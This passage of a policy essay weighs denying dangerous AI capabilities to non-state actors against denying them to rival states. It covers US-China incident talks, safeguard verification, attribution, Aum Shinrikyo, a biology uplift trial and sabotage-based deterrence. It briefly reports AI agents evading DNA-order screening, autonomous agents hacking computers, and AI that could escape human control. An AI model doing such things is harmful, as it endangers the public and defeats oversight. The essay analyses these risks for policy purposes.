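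Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House later that month. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The governments set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions non-state actors. China's separate account of the meeting came closer, mentioning joint prevention of "the misuse and abuse of AI". Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

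Bessent said future sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But the planned US-China incident channel seems designed mainly for accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that breaks into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and then hire technical staff to do it.

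玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster, proposed a similar list for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to define what counts as a major risk, agree on what they must report and how quickly, decide what happens when one of them fails to report, and bring in more countries.

In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later the United States restricted the renting of chips abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

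Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By then they had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of incidents, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says it is unclear what this would cover or how it would work. Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

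Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The day before, he had told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

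Bessent introduced the talks as a way to keep models from non-state actors, but so far they have dealt more with accidents and military command. The exchange on testing comes closest to his original aim. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Lonergan, who points out that the agreement has no enforcement or verification, thinks the talks are better judged as a confidence-building measure than as arms control. By that standard they have achieved something, but they have not yet kept AI capabilities from anyone.

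### What the two could do together

Chan's collection came out of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Chan makes three proposals for the governments.

He wants common guidelines for how deployed models respond to cyber, chemical and biological requests. Without them, attackers can look for the least restrictive system in either country, which he calls safety arbitrage. This proposal therefore seems the most useful of the three.

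Chan also wants the governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their prompts, the answers they got and their patterns of behaviour. The Russian-speaking attacker described by Amazon used at least two AI services, and neither company could see how the attacker used the other's service. If one service had been American and the other Chinese, no authority would have had both sets of records. China and the United States have shared information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though Chan concedes they did so only to a limited degree.

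His third proposal is a hotline. An attacker could make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other, and officials could use the hotline to work out the source before anyone retaliated.

A denial over a hotline is very weak evidence by itself, because guilty governments deny responsibility too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Washington thinks it equally likely that Beijing did or did not order an attack. If an innocent government always denies responsibility and a guilty one does so 90% of the time, a denial lowers Washington's suspicion only from 50% to 47%. If an innocent government could produce convincing server logs 60% of the time and a guilty one could forge them 10% of the time, receiving the logs would lower the suspicion from 50% to about 14%. The hotline's usefulness would therefore depend on what each side had agreed before the crisis to record and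 hand over.

Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, thinks cooperation is feasible if it concentrates on specific dangers, grows in small steps and doesn't hold back development. Qi would start with both countries separately adopting safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions, along with limited technical exchanges and joint discussions of scenarios. Adopting the safeguards separately would spare each government from having to sign anything or admit that it is following the other's rules.

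### Verification and mistrust

Michael O'Hanlon expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because laboratories and computers have no large, distinctive footprint. Governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Safeguards on public models are an exception, because a foreign government can check them by asking the models questions. American and British testers already run their own tests on Chinese models. If a model refused 300 dangerous requests picked at random from a large set, the testers could be about 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 1% of that set, since a model that answered 1% would refuse all 300 only about 5% of the time. But attackers would keep rewording a request until it worked, so the real failure rate would be higher. Testers also can't easily share a good set of questions about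 making pathogens, because the questions reveal what is dangerous.

Nobody can use this kind of check on a model that its developer keeps for internal use, or one that a government has quietly lent to its own hackers. A verifiable agreement would therefore cover what companies offer the public but not what states do in secret. This gap matters less for stopping lone actors and criminals than it would in an arms-control treaty.

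Mistrust is a bigger problem for sharing information. Records of misuse reveal how a company detects attackers and what its models can do. Semafor mentions a report that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, which suggests that at least one American company would resist opening its best models to joint tests. The two governments may also define misuse differently. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI risks as a matter of regime and party security, so a Chinese list of threat actors might include people whom Americans regard as dissidents.

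Rivals have cooperated despite worse mistrust. Americans and Russians worked together to secure nuclear material for two decades before their governments fell out over Ukraine. O'Hanlon thinks controls on AI will succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. That condition is probably too pessimistic for small steps such as Qi's, but it is a fair warning that those steps might not last long in a crisis over Taiwan.

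### Open models, proxies and other countries

Shared safeguards have little effect on a model that anyone can download and alter, and China has made such models part of its diplomacy. According to The Daily Jagran, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform to the BRICS group of emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems. The United States also supports open-weight models made by its own companies. An agreement would have to specify which weights nobody may publish, and neither government has publicly put that question on the agenda.

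The most likely place to start is models' ability to help with biological weapons. Few customers pay for that ability, so a company could leave it out without losing much business, whereas cyber skills help make a model good at programming. Beijing would also gain a way to enforce such a limit if its draft licensing rules for model weights take effect.

State-backed groups fall between the categories of state and non-state actor. Resolution 1540 forbids governments to support non-state actors who seek the weapons it covers. A government that uses a hacking group can say the group acts on its own. If someone proves the connection, the government can treat the group as part of the state, and therefore outside the rules for non-state actors. It is also unlikely to report its own group through an incident channel. On 20 November Bessent defended the American lead in AI as protection against "dangerous"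 Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As long as one party to the talks suspects the other of backing some of the attackers, it won't share everything it knows about them.

A government can keep some control over a group it sponsors by letting the group use a model on the government's own servers. It can then watch what the group does and cut off its access, which it can't do after handing over the weights. A sponsor that fears what the group might do later has a good reason to choose the servers. If sponsors did so, proxies would carry out more espionage and sabotage, but the most dangerous models would not necessarily spread more widely.

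Zheng agrees that the two powers should cooperate but thinks this would not be enough, because attackers would move to whichever country regulated least. Zheng attributes the nuclear regime partly to a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. For AI, Zheng would give up on comprehensive denial and concentrate on the most catastrophic uses, starting with red lines that the two powers agree on and then taking them to regional bodies and the United Nations.

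The invented rates from the start of this section support Zheng's argument. With a rate of 0.25 for the rest of the world, American and Chinese restraint together gains four years. If developers elsewhere were as productive as the Chinese, with a rate of 1, it would gain only one year. An agreement between the two countries would therefore help a lot now, but less as others catch up.

Beijing wants the UN to have the central role in what comes next, while Washington opposes global regulation. Many poorer countries want open models and, as Qi points out, lack the regulators and police to control misuse. They would probably accept duties more readily if those duties came with help, as the Resolution 1540 committee tries to arrange, than if the two richest AI powers simply told them what they could not download.

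### Whether blame would restrain a state

Fear of retaliation gives a state a strong reason not to hand terrorists a bomb, as Lieber and Press argued, but only if the victim is likely to work out who supplied it. Suppose a government would gain $B$ by secretly passing on a capability and would lose $C$ if the victim blamed it, and that $p$ is the chance of blame. It has reason to hold back if

$$pC > B$$

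If $p$ is 0.9, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. If $p$ is 0.05, the penalty has to be 20 times the gain. Retaliation for mass murder could easily be that severe, but a victim who is only 5% sure of the culprit won't go to war over it, so poor attribution makes punishment milder as well as less likely.

Qi and Zheng both say that AI makes attribution harder. Anthropic could link GTG-1002 to the Chinese state because the group worked on Anthropic's servers. When attackers run a downloaded model, the only record of its use is on their own machines. A pathogen carries no obvious mark of the model that helped design it. Investigators might still identify the model by seizing the attackers' computers and comparing any weights they found with known models, and they would try much harder after a catastrophe than after a theft. But they would still need to find out who supplied the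 model.

| What a government does | Possible sources | Effect of the fear of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a group a nuclear weapon | A handful of states | Strong |
| Secretly gives a group an unpublished model | The few holders of comparable models, and anyone who robbed them | Moderate while such models are rare |
| Allows a company to publish a model | Known to everyone | Weak, because the publisher chose none of the users |
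| Loses a model to thieves | Known if the government admits it | May improve security or encourage concealment |

A state secretly giving a model to a non-state group is the case most like secretly giving it a nuclear weapon. If attackers show an ability that no public model has, and only five organisations hold a model with that ability, investigators can start with those five. This stops working once someone publishes an equivalent model, which at the recent pace takes about half a year. By then a secret gift would also be nearly pointless, because the group could download the equivalent itself. States therefore have the most reason to fear blame in the months when a gift would do the most damage, provided investigators can tell from the attack that an advanced model was involved.

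The comparison with the bomb fails for published models. Everyone knows which company released a model and which government allowed it, so nobody needs to trace its origin. But a published model may have millions of ordinary users, and its publisher can truthfully say that it never dealt with the attackers. A government that promised to retaliate for such a release would be threatening a country over a lawful product. The American government would also have to explain why it allows American companies to publish models.

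Threats over stolen models have a different flaw, which is that a government will probably keep quiet about a theft if admitting it invites retaliation. Other countries will then lose months in which they could have prepared. Litwak warns that too much emphasis on punishment over nuclear material makes states less willing to cooperate. His warning applies more strongly to model weights, because a government can lose a copy without anyone else ever finding out. A channel for reporting incidents therefore needs to give governments a reason to disclose losses.

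A rule modeled on Resolution 1540 avoids some of this by making governments answer for their controls instead of for what criminals eventually do. A government would be at fault if it had no law against supplying dangerous models, didn't require companies to secure their weights, or hid a theft, even if no attack followed. It would not be at fault merely because a determined thief got through. Other governments could judge compliance with some of these duties from public laws and tests of public models, without proving who armed whom. Enforcement would be the weak point, as it is for Resolution 1540, and the two governments best placed to enforce a rule on AI would also have the most to secure.

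## Whether mass harm is likelier from states or from non-state actors

A government has limited money and diplomatic influence, which it must divide between keeping AI from a rival state and keeping it from terrorists. How it should divide them depends on which is more likely to cause mass harm, and on how much AI would change what each can do or wants to do.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product of three things: how often people attempt an attack, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much harm a success does. If you split the attempt rate into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, the same formula covers states:

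$$E = N \times a \times p \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of actors, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the number of deaths from a success. States are fewer and more capable than non-state groups, and a victim can retaliate against their territory and leaders. The threat of retaliation does not deter all non-state groups. The table uses invented numbers to show possible effects of these differences.

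| Case | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Successful attacks per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 10 | 0.001 | 50% | 10 million | 0.005 | 50,000 |
| Weak groups | 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Groups that succeed ten times as often | 100 | 0.01 | 10% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Weak groups that could start a pandemic | 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 10 million | 0.01 | 100,000 |

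With these numbers, weak groups carry out twice as many successful attacks as states, but states account for 98% of the expected deaths. So the more likely attacker can be the less dangerous one. Even if groups succeeded ten times as often, they would still cause far fewer expected deaths than states. They would overtake states only if a single successful attack could kill as many people as a war.

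Nobody knows the real values. Bunn and Mueller reached very different figures for nuclear terrorism alone. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether each quantity is likely to rise, not by how much, and they do not estimate the risk of war between great powers.

Historically, states have caused the worst harm. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, while the deadliest terrorist attack on record, in September 2001, killed about 3,000. Nine states can already kill millions with nuclear weapons, without AI, so denying AI to one of them would leave most of its capacity for mass harm intact. AI matters for such a state mainly if it changes how willing the state is to attack, but it could give a small group a capacity for harm that no such group has ever had.

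Most groups may not want that capacity. Kempkey and colleagues note that terrorists with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, and risk losing its support if they kill indiscriminately. The danger comes from the few groups that lack such ties or have a religious reason to want a catastrophe.

### Harm that one small group could do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these two dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what would happen if humanity drew a black ball, meaning a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade, which is a much higher threshold than mass harm.

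One kind of black ball, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", is a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that a single person or small group could cause devastation with it. He thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce material. Another kind, "safe first strike", is a technology that only powerful actors can use but that rewards whoever attacks first.

The risk of mass harm from small groups depends heavily on how many people are able to cause it. Bostrom assumes that every society contains a few people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million is like that. If only 1,000 specialists can use a weapon, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them would want to, but if 10 million people can use it, about ten would. Threats would not deter those ten, so a government has to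 keep the capability from spreading, catch them in time, or make the attack less harmful.

For harm that only states could do, the number of actors stays small whatever happens, and their incentives matter more than their number. A rival that fears a surprise attack may attack first, so reassuring it and being able to strike back can be more useful than denying it the capability.

AI could contribute to either danger. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that it might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would let one state destroy another's nuclear forces before they could be used. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, is less alarmed. He expects AI to help the hiding side too, for example with decoys and faked satellite images, and thinks it will speed up and distort nuclear deterrence without ending it. It is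 easier to study whether AI could give small groups the power to do mass harm, because at least one group has tried hard to get that power without AI.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group on record. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the study's early stages, summarises it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

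By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that the cult should bring it about, so a threat of retaliation would have done little to deter him.

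Aum Shinrikyo set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Danzig and colleagues estimate that members made 450 tonnes of supposedly toxic liquid that year. The cult sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice. In 1993 the cult tried again with a different agent. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some pets and birds died, but no people were harmed.

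Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a harmful organism. The people in charge had no practical experience with bacteria, and they moved to mass production without evidence that their product worked. In one case they tested it on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it over Tokyo anyway. He adds that even if the cult had solved this problem, it would almost certainly have failed at a later one.

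Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained at the launch of his study that someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Rosenau concluded from Aum's failure with biological weapons that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people had claimed.

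Aum is a single, unusual case. Bleek says the cult's own bungling did as much to stop it as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. An AI model might have pointed out some of the scientists' mistakes, but the cult had already ignored its own test on mice, which showed that the product was useless, and it might have ignored the model too. A model would be most useful to people who are competent enough to act on its advice but don't know enough to succeed without it.

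### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no such experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers taught them safety but no biology, and left them to work out which equipment and materials to use.

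Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI passed by completing the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

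The models helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI users' confidence in their models fell during the study.

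The result surprised people who study these risks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to predict the outcome. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. Both figures were too high, which suggests that the forecasters overestimated novices as well as models.

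However, the trial can't show that the models were useless. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.6 times.

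A range that wide matters because a weapons project has many steps. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of getting past each of four independent barriers. Its chance of getting past all four is 0.16%, or one in 625. If AI makes success at each barrier 1.4 times as likely, the overall chance rises to about 0.6%, and if 2.6 times as likely, it rises to 7.3%, or about one in 14. Both multipliers are consistent with the trial, but the calculation overstates AI's effect by assuming it helps equally at every barrier. AI can't buy materials or build a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues supplied both in the trial.

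### What later evidence adds

The models in that trial are now well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Most other studies measure what people can do on paper or on a computer, where AI helps much more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials with human participants, reports that the study had 57 novices. It also includes an earlier trial that found no significant benefit from 2023 models when teams planned an attack.

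The newest trial is much weaker evidence. Before releasing its model Beam in November 2026, the AI developer Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The study also had no group without AI, so it could show only whether Beam was more dangerous than a model anyone can already download. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

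AI might help people with some training more than it helps beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more out of models because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Aum's chief biologist falls between an expert and the Boston undergraduates, and no large laboratory trial has tested people like him. The trial is therefore better evidence about a lone beginner than about an organised group with one or two scientists.

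Developers mostly plan for beginners too. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve AI developers in April 2026 and found that three didn't describe any attacker. Many of the others focused on people with a basic technical education when discussing biological weapons. According to Google DeepMind's policy, the actors a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. If so, the safeguards on a developer's service protect against novices more than the security around the model's weights does, at least until someone publishes an equally capable model.

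Attackers have gained little from AI so far. According to Kempkey and colleagues, people used AI to help plan several attacks in 2025, but there is limited evidence that AI made the attacks worse than traditional methods would have. In Europe in 2024, terrorists still relied on arson, bombs, knives and guns, and used AI mainly for propaganda. Criminals have gained more from AI in hacking, which requires no laboratory, but their use of it has not yet caused mass harm.

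AI has therefore removed part of the groups' weakness, mostly in reading, planning and computer work. Their weakness in practical work remains but may be shrinking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on tests of laboratory automation. If machines can do the manual work, a group will no longer need the hands-on skill that Aum's scientists lacked, although it will still need access to the machines.

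### Deterring superpowers and denying terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a different policy for each kind of actor. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no superpower would let a rival build an AI capable enough to dominate everyone else or escape human control. Any state that tried could expect the others to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the United States and China.

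The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would start by spying on the rival's developers, then secretly interfere with the training of their models. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first by hacking and then physically, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these stages to one another in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and to accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

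*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so governments should limit what terrorists can do instead of trying to influence what they want. Its plan covers chips, model weights and the safeguards on deployed models. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the recipient, owners would have to report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. New firmware could let a chip detect its location and shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country.

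These measures would make it harder to smuggle thousands of chips into a hostile state. They would do less to stop a small group, because a chip could determine its location only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is precise enough to show which country the chip is in but not who is using it, and a terrorist could rent a few chips in a country where they are legal.

Critics of the deterrence half usually object that a government can't sabotage a dangerous project in time unless it knows the project is dangerous. Rehman points out that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and that some American officials still doubted the result. No similar sign would reveal that a rival had crossed a threshold in AI. DeepSeek's cheap models surprised American observers, although the company had published them.

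A government that acted on poor intelligence would often attack the wrong target. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous, and spies flag 80% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. About 70% of the flagged projects would be harmless, and sabotaging any of them could provoke retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the threat of sabotage gives a rival a reason to allow inspections, which would improve the intelligence. They also think most AI companies are easy to spy on, because their staff rely on ordinary phones and office software. Both points have some force. Large data centres are visible from space, and a spy inside a company may learn what its models can do. But two projects in identical buildings can produce very different systems. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous project needs, so such projects will probably become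 harder to detect.

MAIM is also meant to stop only one kind of state threat, a bid for dominance. A state could use far less advanced AI to help it attack a power grid, and existing threats of retaliation would have to deter that, as they do now.

### The case for denying states first

Some people would put rival states first because non-state groups get their capabilities from states. Kempkey and colleagues collect evidence that war zones spread military skills. About nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of deaths from terrorism, happen in countries in conflict. Researchers counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Iran has its drones tested in Ukraine and passes improved versions to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group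 HTS, although the same reporting says this help played a modest role in the group's success.

Kempkey and colleagues think such transfers are highly likely to make terrorists' attempts more successful as AI improves. They concede that so far they have seen only human skills transferred this way, not AI capabilities.

This is a good argument for restraining sponsors, but a weaker one for denying them AI. A group can get a model without a sponsor, because companies publish models about half a year behind the frontier. It needs a sponsor for things it can't download, such as training, materials and a safe place to work, and a state can supply all of those without a frontier model of its own. Since most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, rules about what companies publish would do more to keep AI from terrorists than slowing China by a few months would.

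Others would give priority to keeping dangerous capabilities from states because states could do greater harm. AI might help a state disable another country's essential systems all at once, and a state has the staff, laboratories and delivery systems to use what an AI designs. Judging by history, states are also more likely to cause harm on the largest scale.

However, denial is a poor remedy for that danger. Chip controls have delayed China by only months, and they could also make a rival more willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state that expects to fall permanently behind in AI might also consider a preventive attack. Under the formula, if controls halve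 the harm a rival could do but make it three times as likely to attack, the expected harm rises by half.

Defenders of the controls can answer that a rival that expects to win may also be more willing to attack, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. But states also fear retaliation, and there are few enough of them to negotiate, as the United States and China have begun to do. Nothing comparable restrains a group like Aum, so keeping a capability out of its reach can prevent attacks that nothing else would. Mass harm is probably still more likely to come from states, but denying access can reduce the risk from non-state actors more than the risk from states.

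### Buying time

Denying dangerous AI capabilities to non-state actors works only for a time. Toner wants governments to use any delay to prepare, and also objects to permanent denial on political grounds. To keep an old capability from everyone, governments would have to control smaller and smaller computers, and eventually home computers.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think nonproliferation is close to unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that it makes societies more fragile, because it concentrates AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They would put the main defences at the points an attack has to pass through. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it and whether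 or not they used AI.

Aum's history gives their approach some support. Ordinary supply controls and policing delayed the cult without the authorities knowing that it had a weapons programme. It avoided buying organisms from legitimate collections, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace the purchase, so it turned to worse sources. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. Officers also took samples in 1993 after neighbours complained, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A quick laboratory test might have exposed the programme two years earlier.

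Defences such as the screening of DNA orders, which Toner wants governments to strengthen, need improving too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median expert on a test of evading this screening.

Delaying the release of a dangerous capability reduces risk only if people use the time to build defences. Suppose a capability adds a 1% chance of a mass-harm attack each year it is public without defences in place, and the defences take five years to build. If the capability becomes public when work on the defences starts, the total risk is about 5%. If a developer holds it back for the first year of that work, the risk falls to about 4%, and a three-year delay lowers it to about 2%. But if nobody starts on the defences until the capability is public, the risk is about 5% however long the delay.

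Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defences can catch up in the areas that matter most. Many existing viruses have no cure, and the operators of power grids and water systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they can't shut the systems down or the company that wrote the software has closed. Hendrycks and colleagues would let people share a dual-use technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about software, where automated tools for finding flaws have so far helped defenders a great deal. Both views can be right about different systems, since a web browser gets repairs every few weeks while a water plant may wait a decade.

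The hardest case would be a capability that favours attackers, that a small group could use, and that still has no defence when the delay ends. Bostrom thinks a world with such a capability could protect itself only with extremely effective policing, and he describes a system in which everyone wears a device that constantly monitors them. Toner's objection to policing home computers applies even more strongly to this system.
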